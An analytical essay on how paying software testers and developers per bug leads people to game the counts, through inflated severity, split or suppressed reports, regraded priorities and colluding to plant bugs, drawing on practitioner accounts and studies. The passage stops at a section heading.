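Some schemes give more points for serious bugs, so testers can earn more by overstating severity. Suppose a trivial bug earns 1 point and a moderate one earns 3. A tester with 20 trivial bugs has 20 points. If the tester grades ten of them as moderate, the total rises to 40 without any new reports. The inflated grades also mislead anyone who uses them to decide what to fix first.

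The evidence that people adjust such grades is indirect. Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen, in *Who Tested My Software?*, found that people tended to overrate the importance of defects in their own products or projects when parts of the organization competed for resources. *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem* (2025), a post on Scrum.org, describes people manipulating priorities after individual bonuses came to depend on the number of high-priority bugs. Neither source directly measures testers raising grades for pay, but both suggest that grades change when money or resources depend on them.

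Even honest grades can reward the wrong work. Dorans gives the example of a crash on the "golden path", the main route through a game. Anyone who plays the game will hit it, so the points go to whoever reports it first. Another tester may earn the same number of points for spending days working out the exact steps that trigger a rare crash, which makes that crash far easier to fix.

Testers can also raise their counts by working where bugs are plentiful. This is often sensible, but a tester rewarded for bug counts has reason to stay there too long and to avoid stable code whose failure would be serious. Counts also depend on the type of testing. Kaner notes that regression testing, which repeats tests the program has already passed, often finds fewer bugs than exploratory testing, in which testers devise new tests as they learn about the program. He expects assignments to look unfair once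 they influence raises.

A tester who reports many bugs may have tested less of the program. Bolton points out that investigating and reporting bugs takes time away from new tests, and that some bugs block access to parts of the program. Suppose a test takes 5 minutes and each bug takes another 25 minutes to investigate and report. In six hours, a tester who finds no bugs can run 72 tests. A tester who finds eight spends 200 minutes on them, which leaves time for only 32 tests. The second tester has done useful work but knows much less about the rest of the program.

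### Work that produces few reports

Some of the most valuable testing adds little to a bug count. Alan Page had a quota of ten bugs a week at Microsoft. Under that quota, Kaner's tester who hunted for release-blocking bugs would have met about a tenth of the target in a month with four reports.

In the other case from Kaner's column, the senior tester spent five weeks checking a product's graphics filters, a risky area. Two testers had already found surprisingly few bugs there, which could have meant that the code was good or that the testing was poor. The senior tester assessed both the code and the testing, and concluded that the first two had done good work. The main result was a reason to trust the low bug count, and a scheme that pays for bugs would have paid all three testers badly for it.

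Coaching causes a similar loss for the coach. Suppose a tester who files one report an hour spends five hours teaching a colleague, who then files two more reports a week for ten weeks. The team gains 20 reports and loses 5. At $10 a report, the colleague earns an extra $200 and the coach loses $50. Kaner makes the same point about helping another tester build a tool and about documenting tests. The multitask model predicts that testers will cut back on this kind of work.

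Paying by bug count also puts careful investigators at a disadvantage. According to Osterman, the most valuable tester on a team is often one who investigates the causes of a bug and makes sure that others can reproduce it. These testers don't report the most bugs, because they spend as much time on one good report as others spend on several minor ones.

### What the usual defences stop

Managers who want to keep the count commonly repair it by weighting reports by severity, counting only the bugs that developers fix, or comparing testers who work on the same area.

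Weighting bugs by severity makes trivial ones less profitable, but only if somebody other than the tester sets or checks the grades. It doesn't stop testers from splitting a serious bug into several reports, and each extra report now earns more. In *Performance Appraisal of Software Testers*, Kanij and colleagues propose a form with three levels of difficulty and four of severity, weighted according to their own experience. Allowing for difficulty helps testers who work on stable code, but a manager has to judge how hard each bug was to find. Two of the managers who reviewed the form thought that only its definitions of difficulty and severity were unclear.

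Counting only fixed bugs excludes bogus reports, duplicates and quibbles that developers reject. It still includes split reports, as the password dialog shows, and trivial bugs, which are often the quickest to fix. Mäntylä and colleagues found that bugs reported by developers had the highest fix rates and those reported by specialized testers had the lowest, perhaps because developers report bugs they already intend to fix. A manager who counted only fixed bugs would therefore rate the specialists worst, even though a low fix rate doesn't show that their bugs were less important.

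Bug counts depend partly on which code a tester is assigned, and comparing testers on the same area corrects for this. Microsoft's post on performance indicators lists several reasons why equally good testers get different counts: the code's complexity, its age, the developer's experience, and whether anyone thought through the requirements before writing it. Two people who test the same code at the same time face the same conditions, but the company pays twice for the same testing. They also have reason to race, since the slower tester's reports become duplicates.

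Two testers are hard to compare even when their assignments and results are identical. Bach imagines two testers who test the same thing and find the same two bugs, but one takes half as long. The faster tester may be more productive, or the slower one may have tested more carefully. Bach doubts that he could always tell which was better, even by watching them work.

| Defence | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves | New trouble |
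|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by severity | Much of the gain from trivial bugs | Splitting, near-duplicates | Inflated grades, races to report obvious crashes |
| Counting only fixed bugs | Bogus reports, rejected quibbles and duplicates | Splitting, trivial bugs that are easy to fix | Fights over resolutions |
| Same area for each tester | Gains from choosing a buggy area | Splitting, trivial bugs, inflated grades | Races to file first, duplicated work |

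A company could combine all three and add a reviewer who merges split reports, corrects the grades and settles disputes. That would stop most of the padding. But Dorans warns that this refereeing causes animosity and takes time from testing. Testers who coach or build tools would still lose out. Having read every report, the reviewer would also know a good deal about each tester that the final number leaves out.

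### How managers say they appraise testers

The surveys by Kanij, Merkel and Grundy suggest that managers disagree on how to appraise testers. In the later survey, 78% of the 18 project managers worked in organizations with a formal appraisal process. Of the 17 who gave a view, 12 wanted a specialized process for testers and 5 wanted the same process as for other employees.

The paper is less clear about how many organizations already had an appraisal process specific to testers. It reports 14 of 18 (77.8%), which leaves four without one. But it also reports that 14% of those without one had no appraisal method at all, which is impossible in a group of four. Two out of 14 is about 14%, so the paper may have switched the groups, in which case most of the organizations had no process specific to testers.

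The managers also suggested measures other than bug counts. Four proposed the number of test cases run in a given time, and four proposed the number of bugs found after delivery. Three proposed performance indicators agreed in advance, and only one proposed the quality of bug reports. Counting test cases has the same weakness as counting bugs because, as Bach points out, testers can produce many simple ones. The number of bugs found after delivery is harder for a tester to manipulate, but Bolton notes that these bugs may come from a rushed schedule, poor testing by the programmers, or a reasonable decision to ship with known problems.

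Testers answered differently in the earlier survey of 104 people by Kanij and colleagues, rating the quality of bug reports as significantly more important than the severity of the bugs. In an open question, 8.7% added communication with developers and 6.7% added knowledge of the field in which customers use the software. Only one person suggested bugs in the live product, for which testers might prefer not to be held responsible.

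A count may still help a manager or researcher decide where to look. Iivonen, Mäntylä and Itkonen, in *Characteristics of High Performing Testers*, used defect databases at three Finnish companies to identify testers who found many bugs. They then interviewed three of these testers and a development manager at each company. Interviewees at all three companies cited good defect reports and experience with the product and its field, and less often mentioned skill in planning and designing tests. But the researchers did not interview testers with low counts, so the study cannot show whether the count had picked out the best people, and it might well have missed a tester who hunted for blocking bugs.

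### Judging the work itself

Kaner's alternative is a qualitative appraisal, described in the slides for his talk *Measuring the Effectiveness of Software Testers* (2006). He reads a sample of each tester's bug reports over time, first skimming them to see whether he understands them. Then he tries to reproduce the failure, simplify the steps and work out what the tester missed. If a report describes a failure with an extreme value, he asks whether the tester also tried ordinary ones. He has to do this as the reports come in, because he can't easily reproduce a bug once it's fixed.

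Every week he also visits the testers at their desks and asks to see their best work and their most interesting bugs and tests. He asks what could go wrong in the area they are testing, how they know, and how they are checking for it. Then he interviews the people who depend on them, including programmers, technical support and documentation staff. He asks what they expected from the tester, what the tester did, and what they still had to do themselves. He adapts the appraisal to the job, so he does not judge someone who builds tools by the quality of their bug reports.

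This removes much of the reward for gaming the count. A manager who reads both halves of a split report will see that they describe one bug, and colleagues can describe coaching that the tracking system doesn't record. Bach similarly collects information every day and takes stock of each tester about once a week, because he thinks the process works less well when left until just before the review.

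In Microsoft's *measuring testers*, James Whittaker advises test managers not to count anything concrete, including bugs, their severity and test cases. He would throw away the leader boards for finding bugs, or at least stop using them to assign bonuses. He wants managers to ask instead how much better a tester has made the developers. He argues that repairing a bug brings only a passing improvement, while a developer who understands the mistake will make fewer in future. He quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare's view that the real value of tests is that they expose weaknesses in the methods and skill of the people who produce the code.

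Paying testers per bug penalizes them for helping developers improve. Suppose 20 of the 60 bugs that a tester reports in one release come from the same programming mistake, and the tester teaches the developers to avoid it. If the next release is otherwise similar, the tester reports 40 bugs and, at $10 each, earns $200 less. Whittaker does not explain how to measure the developers' improvement. Bugs may also become rarer because the developers gained experience or the release was smaller. A manager could ask the developers whether the tester helped them, but Kaner warns that ratings by programmers can become popularity contests that discourage testers from raising unwelcome problems.

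Another option is to agree on goals with each tester, which Microsoft's *Assessing Tester Performance* recommends over giving everyone identical goals. It criticizes one common goal, "Find the majority of bugs in my feature area," because nobody knows how many bugs there are, and the majority might not include the most important ones. If the agreed goal is a number of bugs, testers again have an incentive to pad the count.

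Counts can remain useful when nobody's pay depends on them. A team can compare the bugs it found by exploratory testing with those it found by regression testing to decide where to spend its time. Dorans finds the data rich once testers have no reason to distort it, and would use it to map where bugs cluster and to compare the bugs the team caught with those it missed. Testers can look at their own totals to see what kinds of bugs they tend to overlook. But they have to believe that those totals are private, since Bach expects the side effects to begin as soon as testers suspect that someone is measuring them by the count.

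### The objection that judgment is subjective

Kanij and colleagues call Kaner's approach plausible but say that no research results support it. It is time-consuming and subjective, and it requires trained, experienced managers. A tester who gets along badly with the manager may reasonably prefer a number the manager cannot change.

A bug count is also subjective. The product owner decides what is a bug, someone chooses the severity, and someone else decides whether two reports describe the same fault. The total does not show these decisions. A manager who has read the reports can give reasons for an appraisal, and the tester can dispute those reasons. For managers who insist on a simple number for ranking testers, Kaner recommends a random number generator, which he considers fairer than a bug count and possibly more accurate.

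To limit the bias of a single reviewer, Kaner also draws on several projects and on people with different interests. He asks them for examples, looks for patterns in their answers, and tries to find out why any answers conflict. Testers must also believe that the process is fair, because those who distrust it are more likely to manipulate it. These steps add to the time the method takes, and Kaner does not test whether two managers who followed them would reach the same verdict on the same tester.

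In the 2002 version of his slides, Kaner says his method is for feedback or for deciding whom to keep or lay off, "not for quantifying the raise". He considers raises too small, too influenced by popularity and too far outside a manager's control to reflect performance well. His method therefore doesn't help a company divide a bonus fund. Kaner and Bond also hold that higher stakes call for stronger validation. Losing a job is worse than losing a bonus, so by their rule, using these appraisals for layoffs would require better evidence than Kaner gives.

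## Counting bugs against developers

A manager can also count bug reports against the developers who wrote the faulty code. Unlike testers paid per report, developers who lose money or standing over each report want the count to be low. They can lower it by writing more careful code, as the manager hopes, but they can also lower it in other ways that take less time.

Which ways of gaming a bug count work depends on the number the manager uses. *Juking the Stats* (2015), a developer's blog post, describes a team meeting about the "bug injection rate", or how many bugs a person or team creates, sometimes as a ratio to the bugs they fix or the features they deliver. Fixing a bug doesn't lower a plain count of bugs created, so a developer can keep that count low only by preventing bugs or keeping them off the record. A count of open bugs falls by the same amount whether somebody fixes the bug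 or just closes the report.

Suppose each recorded bug costs a developer $50. A tester has just found one, and the developer can respond in several ways:

| Response | Cost to the developer | What happens to the bug | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | $50 and the repair time | Usually repaired | The full report |
| Ask the tester to leave it out | A favour owed to the tester | Repaired quietly, or forgotten | Nothing |
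| Dispute the report | Time spent arguing | Stays, if the developer wins | The report and the argument |
| Have its priority lowered | A talk with whoever sets it | Waits longer | The report, with a misleading grade |

The developer can also avoid risky work from the start, so that there are fewer bugs to find.

A developer can gain by disputing a bug report even when the argument is weak. A one-in-five chance of avoiding a $50 penalty is worth $10 on average, which covers 12 minutes of arguing at $50 an hour. The developer may gain more by quietly offering the tester a favour not to file the report. If the tester would earn $10 for filing it, any favour worth between $10 and $50 leaves both of them better off.

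### Bugs kept out of the tracker

Joel Spolsky's company sold a bug tracker called FogBUGZ. Such products typically showed the number of bugs per programmer per day, but in a 2003 post on his blog, Joel on Software, he explains why he left that report out. He expected bad managers to use it to punish programmers with high counts and reward those with low ones. Whenever a tester tried to enter a bug, the programmer would then argue that it wasn't really a bug, or would say, "Please don't enter it, I'll fix it on the side for you." Eventually nobody would want to use the tracker.

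Spolsky also had a commercial reason. Customers who stop using a tracker don't upgrade it, buy more licences or recommend it to friends. He accepted that leaving out features lost him some initial sales, and he gave word of mouth as one reason sales had risen by about 200% since the previous year. But he called his reasoning partly speculation and said he couldn't prove it. The sales figures are weak evidence, because they don't isolate the effect of one missing report.

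*The Darker Side of Metrics* (Hoffman, 2000), by a consultant with more than 25 years in software, gives more direct evidence. It describes developers and testers who kept "pocket lists" of bugs they hadn't reported. Reporting a bug made the code look bad and obliged the developer to deal with it. Some lists held only problems that the developer had already noticed and fixed, while others held bugs that other people were likely to run into.

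In one of Hoffman's cases, a manager publicly criticized people who had more than five bugs against their modules. The project had 40 modules, and from then on it almost always had exactly 200 reported bugs and never more. At five per module, that total means nearly every module must have been at the limit. Modules of different size and difficulty would be unlikely to all have the same number of bugs, so the total mostly reflected the manager's limit.

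Hoffman also saw testers withhold bug reports to befriend developers who were under pressure to reduce the number of open bugs. Elsewhere, testers recorded a bug only after the developer had a fix ready, which made repairs look fast. Hoffman's cases show how suppression works, but they can't be checked because he changed details to protect the people involved and sometimes combined several companies into one story.

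In a blog post for Atlassian (2012), which makes the tracking system Jira, a tester describes covert attempts to change a project's defect count. Sometimes the request to drop a bug came from a developer, and sometimes from a middle manager who wanted to look good to superiors. The usual arguments were that the bug was lame, that no requirement covered it, or that the developer already knew about it. Each can be a fair reason not to fix a bug, but a tester could still file the report and record the reason in it.

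Pressure to report fewer bugs often grows as a deadline approaches. In *Measuring the Extent of Testing*, Kaner (2001) lists what he expects when managers want the rate of new bugs to fall. Testers repeat old tests instead of looking for new bugs, report problems informally, or hold reports until after a milestone, and some of those reports are lost. Managers may send testers to the movies before the numbers are due. Programmers ignore bugs they find themselves until a tester reports them.

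All this can happen without any money at stake. *How do we measure software bugs in a healthier way?*, a software engineer's blog post, describes a company that periodically calculated a "Zero Bug Balance" for each project:

new balance = old balance + bugs found − bugs fixed

A balance above zero was bad, and a rising one was worse, though the only penalty was public embarrassment. Even so, someone cautioned the engineer against labelling issues as bugs because the last numbers had been poor. The engineer could instead file the issue without the label, or make a mental note and forget it until the problem came back. The engineer suggests adding bugs found to bugs fixed instead of subtracting one from the other, so that finding a bug always helps the score, but acknowledges that someone who was bored could then raise the score by splitting one bug into many.

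### Inspections that count against the author

A similar problem can arise before testing begins. In an inspection, colleagues read a developer's work and record the faults they find. Wiegers's *A Little Help from Your Friends*, a chapter of a 2002 book on peer reviews, describes a company whose inspections had been successful for two years when the development manager announced that finding more than five bugs in one inspection would count against the developer.

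Wiegers heard about the policy when it was new and predicted how developers might respond. They might stop submitting their work for inspection, or refuse to inspect a colleague's. Inspectors might tell the author about a fault privately, or hold an unofficial review first to filter the bugs out. They might debate whether something is a defect, which counts against the author, or a question, which doesn't. Authors might also submit their work in small pieces. Code with 20 faults exceeds the limit if colleagues inspect it all at once, but not if the author divides it into five pieces with four faults each.

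His remedy is to combine the figures from several inspections so that managers can't link them to particular authors. At another organization, a manager was delighted that inspection data would help him measure his engineers. After a colleague explained the danger, he agreed not to look at results from individual inspections and told the engineers so, which reduced their resistance. NASA's software engineering handbook rules out using defects found in inspections to evaluate authors. On a very small team, though, the manager may have to take part in the inspection, and the engineers must then trust the manager to disregard the defects found when evaluating them.

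### What managers lose when the count falls

Managers use the tracking system to decide when a product can ship. In a Microsoft (2010) blog post, the developer Raymond Chen explains that nearly all software projects judge progress by the numbers of outstanding and fixed bugs. Some bugs take far longer to fix than others, but as long as the mix stays about the same, the number of bugs is roughly proportional to the remaining work.

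Suppose a team knows of 80 bugs at the end of January, all of them in the tracking system. It repairs 20 a week, so the manager expects to need four weeks. The company then starts cutting bonuses for each recorded bug. During February the team creates as many bugs as it repairs, but developers persuade testers to leave new ones out of the system:

| | End of January | End of February |
|---|---|---|
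| Bugs the team knows about | 80 | 80 |
| Bugs in the tracking system | 80 | 40 |
| Bugs on private lists or in people's heads | 0 | 40 |
| Repair time the manager expects | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Repair time the team needs | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

The manager sees that the count has halved, credits the bonus for the drop, and schedules the release for two weeks later. If the developers fix only recorded bugs, the product ships with 40 bugs that somebody on the team knew about. If they split their time equally between recorded and unrecorded bugs, clearing the tracker takes four weeks, and the team seems to the manager to have slowed by half.

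The mix of bugs may change too. Simple bugs are the easiest for developers to offer to fix unofficially, so the bugs that remain in the tracker may be harder than average and take longer than the manager expects.

If the developers had disputed 40 reports and had them all closed as "by design", the number of open bugs would also have fallen to 40, and the manager might have made the same mistake. But the reports would still exist, so the manager could notice the sudden rise in "by design" resolutions and read a few, a tester could reopen one, and support staff could find the right report when a customer called. A suppressed bug has no report, so another tester who runs into it has to investigate from the beginning, and nobody can see which parts of the program break most often.

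Disputing a bug takes more time now than suppressing it. If the developer fixes a suppressed bug, the company may lose only the record of it. But nobody else can check whether the developer fixed it, and a developer with a long private list can easily forget an entry.

Some managers prefer a low bug count even when they know it leaves bugs out. In *A Single Bug*, a workplace anecdote retold by The Daily WTF, an employee named Matt objects that the testers have opened a single ticket for many bugs. A vice president shows him a dashboard with red lights for an old release that had many tickets and green lights for the latest release, and explains that management likes releases with only one open ticket.

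A bug count can also fall because developers have improved. Wiegers describes a quality engineer who showed a team summaries of the bugs found in reviews, without naming the authors or their work. Reviewers soon found fewer bugs, and a colleague of Wiegers who knew the team concluded that the developers had learned what to look for. Hiding bugs could have lowered the count too, but nobody on the team had an obvious reason to hide them, because the summaries didn't identify individuals.

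Companies can face the same incentive when customers compare them by published flaws. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, written from a software vendor's point of view, considers a vendor that finds 80% of its security vulnerabilities itself. That vendor could cut its published count by 80% if it stopped looking, but its product would be less safe because attackers could still find the flaws.

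### Lower priorities and early closings

A scheme that counts only serious bugs gives people a reason to rate bugs as less serious. In a 2025 case on Scrum.org, *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem*, a product owner (the person who decides what a team works on next) had annual goals that allowed no more than one high-priority bug per quarter. Exceeding that limit would reduce the product owner's bonus.

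The author, who worked with the organization, noticed that people spent hours in meetings discussing how to classify bugs, and that tickets went from high to medium priority and back. Closer investigation revealed the bonus. Bugs were also moved to other teams so that they wouldn't appear against the product owner's product. The incentive applied to the product owner rather than to a developer, and the product owner could influence both a bug's priority and which team was responsible for it. The organization eventually dropped the goal. The post doesn't report whether the discussions then stopped, which would have been the best test of its explanation.

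Sometimes whole teams regrade bugs to meet a target. *Whack the Mole*, a description of a software team practice, mentions a client with 2,000 bugs in Category 1, its highest priority. The client wanted to cut that number by 60%, and its reward system encouraged teams to meet the goal. The teams moved about 60% of the bugs, roughly 1,200, to Category 2. Some of these changes may have been correct, because a company with 2,000 top-priority bugs has probably graded many of them too high. But the teams got credit for reducing the number of urgent bugs without fixing them.

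People can also game a bug count by timing when bugs are closed. The paper on abuse of metrics describes a development organization that ran its report on open bugs at noon every Friday. Product managers routinely closed bugs at around 11 a.m. and reopened them that afternoon, so the bugs did not appear in the report.

Targets for fixing bugs quickly can lead to poor fixes. The same paper describes a hypothetical security bug in which pressing Ctrl-X crashes a program because it doesn't check its input. A developer in a hurry could make the program check only for Ctrl-X and close the report, though other unexpected input would still crash it. The company would then have to keep fixing and redistributing the program. The paper suggests also measuring how often people reopen bugs because the first fix was inadequate.

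Hoffman describes how staff got around the rules that managers added to stop these tricks. When staff postponed too many bugs, management made them justify each postponement in person. Staff then closed 25 reports as duplicates of one new report, although all the bugs had in common was the part of the program they affected. Once duplicates needed a manager's review, staff closed bugs in bulk as "no fix intended". Management then began to review every reclassification, so reports piled up at the "submitted" stage, where they were not counted in the statistics until a resolution was ready.

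Hoffman also saw people build a bug into the tests. Developers wanted to remove tests that failed because of bugs nobody was going to repair, but management wouldn't let the testers reduce the number of tests. As a compromise, they replaced the expected result with the wrong result the program gave. Those tests then passed because of the bug and would fail if somebody repaired it.

### Arguing over "by design"

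Developers and testers have more reason to argue when one decision affects both their scores. In his Microsoft post, Osterman imagines how a simple disagreement can grow when testers get credit only for bugs that developers fix.

A tester reports that when an administrator creates a file on Windows NT, the system lists the administrators' group as the owner instead of the person who created it. Osterman closes the report as "by design". He explains that the operating system treats all administrators alike so that any of them can change who has access to the file, which would normally end the discussion.

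The tester who wants to protect a bug count asks where this appears in the specification for Osterman's feature. It isn't there, because the behaviour belongs to the operating system, so the tester threatens to file a bug against the specification. Osterman objects that his document shouldn't have to explain all of the system's security rules, and sends the tester to the people who document NT. The tester insists that the problem is Osterman's and won't accept "by design" without seeing an NT specification that describes the behaviour. Osterman gives up and tells the tester to file the bug against his specification.

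The developer now has to document the subtle behaviour himself or find the responsible program manager and file bugs there. Neither task brings the product closer to release. Better documentation might be useful, but it isn't one of the goals in his performance review. The tester benefits because a corrected specification would count as a fixed bug, while the original report would have counted for nothing.

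Osterman presents himself as a developer who wants to save time, and his score does not depend on the number of bugs. If it did, he would have another reason to defend calling a bug "by design", even when the tester was right. Both sides would then have money at stake, and neither could easily admit a mistake.

Counting bugs against developers also affects how people judge each other's motives. In a 1999 column in Software Testing & Quality Engineering, Kaner predicted that programmers would doubt reports from a tester on an incentive. He warned that the political problems get worse when managers also count bugs per programmer. In his 2001 slides, he added that programmers may dismiss reports about the design as testers' attempts to raise their totals.

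Such doubts can be reasonable. Suppose a tester files 20 reports a week and 18 deserve a fix. After the company introduces a bonus, the tester files another 20 a week that don't. A developer who takes 20 minutes to check each report now needs 13 hours and 20 minutes to find the same 18 bugs, instead of 6 hours and 40 minutes. Fewer than half of the reports now deserve a fix, so the developer may check them less carefully and reject a serious one. The tester, who knows that each accepted report costs the developer money, may think an honest rejection is dishonest.

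### Avoiding work that produces bugs

Developers can also lower their count by choosing easy work. Suppose one developer adds a simple screen and creates 1 bug, while another rewrites the code that handles payments and creates 12. At $50 a bug, the first loses $50 and the second loses $600, even if the new payment code is far more reliable than the old. The next time the payment code needs work, an experienced developer has a good reason to avoid it.

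Simple Talk's *Bug Me Not* (2011), an editorial from the software company Red Gate, concedes that judging developers by the bugs in their code will produce much less buggy code, but warns that the company will probably struggle to ship on any reasonable timescale. The editorial gives no data, but its warning fits the multitask model, in which people neglect work that their pay doesn't reward. A company might accept the delay for software that could injure somebody.

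Dividing the number of bugs by the amount of work would make the comparison fairer, but developers could then overstate the amount of work. If a manager counts bugs per feature, a developer can describe one large feature as four small ones and cut the rate by three quarters.

### Bug targets at large companies

Practitioners' accounts of bug-rate targets at large technology companies often leave out the company's name. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Why Teams Cheat on Bug‑Rate Metrics*, a summary of a practitioner's article, describes a monthly rate:

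bug rate = bugs found in the month ÷ developers who submitted code

Here a bug is a defect that somebody other than the developer finds before release, after the developer has declared the feature complete. Usefully, mistakes that developers find themselves before handing over the work don't add to the count. But teams can leave bugs unrecorded, combine several into one record, or turn them into requests for new features. They can also inflate the number of developers by including engineers who wrote little or none of the code. A team with 120 bugs and 40 developers has a rate of 3 bugs per developer. If it records only 100 of the bugs and claims 50 developers, the rate falls to 2.

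The article argues that cheating is rare in teams of fewer than 15 people, where managers know everyone's work closely, and that managers no longer have this knowledge in teams of more than 150. That is plausible, but the summary gives no figures and names no company where anyone measured it.

Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2011) describes "bug jail", the status of developers who exceeded the maximum number of bugs that project management allowed and so could not work on new features. The rules varied between teams, and one possible trigger was a highest-priority bug that was more than 24 hours old.

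Visual Studio Magazine (2012) describes a cap for a whole team. With three bugs allowed per engineer, a team of ten must stop work on new features when it has more than 30 in its backlog. Bugs that the team finds and fixes in the same sprint, a short period of planned work, don't count. Stopping feature work makes more sense as a penalty than a lost bonus, because the team spends the time on repairs and can return to features once it has fixed enough bugs. A team with 30 open bugs may still be tempted to leave the next one out of the backlog, especially near a deadline for new features. Hoffman's project at 200 bugs had no cash penalty either.

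### Conflict that pay does not explain

In 2002, researchers interviewed ten software testing professionals at four US companies (two large, one mid-size and one small) about conflict between testers and developers. They sorted the sources of conflict into process, people and organization. None of the testers and managers described a bonus or penalty for bugs as a cause.

The most common complaint was lack of time. Developers kept writing code until the last minute, sometimes the night before release, leaving testers whatever time remained. Companies often postponed testing or cut it short to meet the delivery date. Tension between developers and testers increased as work slipped.

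They also disagreed about what mattered, with testers thinking more about what users needed and developers more about the technical side. One developer replaced working buttons with new ones that failed in the tester's browser. He changed them back because many users would have the same browser, but forgot a few.

Pride in code was another cause. Many developers saw their code as an extension of themselves and were reluctant to accept that it had errors. Some told testers that the test must be broken. In an extreme case, a developer complained to a manager that a tester was holding up the whole project, although the tester believed the problem was entirely the developer's.

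Testers also felt they had to fight for equal status. One manager joked that engineers would place themselves above God on a diagram. Managers could make this worse, as when a new head of quality assurance ended the good relations her predecessor had built with the developers.

Several of these causes produce the same behaviour as a bug-count incentive. A developer who asks a tester not to file a bug may want to protect a bonus or may simply be embarrassed. The table shows which disputes a company could expect to reduce by removing bugs from its performance reviews:

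| Dispute | Main cause | Likely effect of removing the count |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have two days left because development ran late | Schedule | None |
| A developer blames the test for a real failure | Pride | Little, unless the failure also affects pay |
| Developers ignore a tester's concerns | Status | Little |
| A tester demands a specification to overturn "by design" | Credit only for fixed bugs | Large |
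| A product owner argues about one priority grade for hours | Bonus tied to that grade | Large |
| A developer asks for a bug to stay off the record | Penalty, embarrassment or both | Uncertain |

The causes can combine. A report that arrives on the last evening is unwelcome under any pay scheme, and a penalty gives the developer another reason to reject it. The researchers interviewed only ten people, all on the testing side, so they could not measure how much each cause contributed. Developers might have described the same arguments very differently. But the findings do show that a company can stop counting bugs and still have plenty of conflict.

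### Shared goals

The researchers recommend giving testers and developers common goals and basing performance measures on both timely release and code quality. One manager told them that his testers and developers were excited about seeing their code run on the "hottest network in the world". When testers found a problem, developers offered to fix it right away or suggested a test to catch it next time. On such a team, a bug report helps developers achieve something they want.

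This is one manager's description of his own staff, and people working on a less exciting product, such as an accounting program, may have less to look forward to. The researchers also suggest protecting time for testing, seating the groups near each other, training people to handle conflict, and letting a team look after its product once customers are using it. These measures address the schedule and personal causes, which a new pay scheme would not.

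Testers in integrated teams reported many of the same sources of conflict as testers in separate departments, though they felt they had closer relationships with developers and better access to them. Shared goals also don't settle how to judge one person's work. A shared bonus, like the group bonus in the code-review experiment, pays little for any one person's extra effort.

When testers and developers are rewarded together, the choice of goal matters most. If a company rewards both groups for a low number of recorded bugs, testers no longer have a financial reason to file a report that a developer wants to suppress. If it pays both groups for each bug, both gain when there are more bugs. A goal based on what happens to customers is harder to manipulate through the bug tracker, but it may take months to measure, and a rushed release can spoil the result for people who did their work well.

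## Paying testers and developers for the same bugs

When a company pays testers for finding bugs and developers for fixing them, the two can collude. The developer plants a bug, the tester finds it, the developer fixes it, and both are paid.

### The Defect Black Market

The fullest account of such a scheme is *The Defect Black Market* (2008), from a Visual Studio Magazine column in which Alex Papadimoulis retold stories of software projects gone wrong. It follows Damon, a developer at a midsize warehousing and transportation company in Northern California. The company was overhauling most of its business software, and its chief technology officer (CTO) offered testers $10 for each bug they found and developers $10 for each bug they fixed.

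The developers were skeptical until the end of the first day, when an ordinary day's work had earned each person $30 to $40, the reward for three or four bugs. On the second day the testers double-checked every test, the developers worked through lunch, and the average rose to $50. Everyone worked harder still on the third day. On the fourth, the bugs began to run out. Testers reran the same tests repeatedly and found only a handful of problems, while developers kept reloading the list of unassigned bugs to claim anything new.

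At lunch, one developer went out with a tester instead of his usual teammates. Within minutes, almost every developer had paired up with a tester. In the afternoon the developers turned to new features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Whenever they delivered a change, the testers quickly found small, obscure bugs in it, which the developers quickly fixed. The average for the day was $120 each, or twelve bugs.

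Damon stayed out at first because it felt like cheating. By the sixth day he had changed his mind, since everyone else was getting away with it and bragging. A tester showed him two mistakes he could make in a new part of the program that would earn him and the tester $140 each. Damon wrote the code but hesitated before adding the first mistake. A colleague then told him that the CTO was ending the bonuses, so Damon never planted a bug.

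This is one column's retelling, and Papadimoulis does not name the company. He writes that the market lasted five days, but Damon joins the discussion on the sixth day. The magazine offered $100 for each story it printed, which gave contributors a small reason to improve their stories. Papadimoulis does not say whether or how the CTO found out.

### An older joke

Readers who discussed the column on The Daily WTF, Papadimoulis's website, recognized the plot from *Dilbert*, Scott Adams's comic strip. A manager offers $10 for each bug, and an engineer named Wally says he is going to write himself a minivan. The strip is at least nine years older than the column. In December 1998, a member of the midrange-l mailing list who signed as blair remembered it from "awhile back".

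Another reader on The Daily WTF quoted a version from Adams's *The Dilbert Principle*, the title of both a 1995 newspaper article and a 1996 book. In it, the manager pays the tester and the programmer $20 each per bug. An underground economy in bugs appears at once, and the manager rethinks the plan after one employee makes $1,700 in the first week, equal to 85 bugs, or 17 per working day. Adams may have heard this from a real employee, since he told Salon in 1996 that 300 e-mails a day kept him in touch with the absurdities of business. But the passage does not name a company either.

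The message that reminded blair of the strip described a medium-sized consulting group that had added a year-end bonus based partly on documenting and fixing bugs in the programs its staff produced. The bug count rose about tenfold the following year. Staff may have planted some of these bugs. They may also have started recording small mistakes that they used to fix without telling anyone, which would raise the count just as much. The writer called the group a former client and did not name it.

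There seems to be no documented case in which a named company paid both testers and developers and its staff planted bugs. One reader on The Daily WTF had heard the story from several people, each of whom claimed it had happened to them. Another had heard variations for at least 20 years and wondered whether it had ever happened. A third described the bonus to a coworker, who immediately suggested planting bugs. If the idea comes to people that easily, some employees have probably acted on it, but these accounts don't show how many.

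### One word, eight bugs

Even if Damon's story is partly invented, it shows how little work planting a bug can take. The tester proposed that Damon leave a check on the sender's address incomplete, which he could do by replacing an "And" with an "Or".

Suppose the program should accept an address only if the postcode is valid *and* the sender is a known customer. If Damon writes "or" instead, the program gives the wrong answer whenever exactly one of the two conditions holds:

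| Valid postcode? | Known customer? | Correct program | Program with "Or" | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Pass |
| Yes | No | Rejects | Accepts | Fail |
| No | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Fail |
| No | No | Rejects | Rejects | Pass |

Testers usually try several addresses of each kind, so one wrong word can make many tests fail. In the story it makes eight fail, and the company counts each failure as a bug, so the tester and Damon each earn $80 for the eight. The second mistake, using the original address instead of the validated one, makes six more tests fail. This raises their earnings to $140 each, so the company would pay $280 to repair two small mistakes.

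This has the same effect as report splitting, but the tester does not have to divide anything because a single mistake already fails several tests. If the company counted mistakes instead of failed tests, the same plan would pay only $20 each.

### When a planted bug pays

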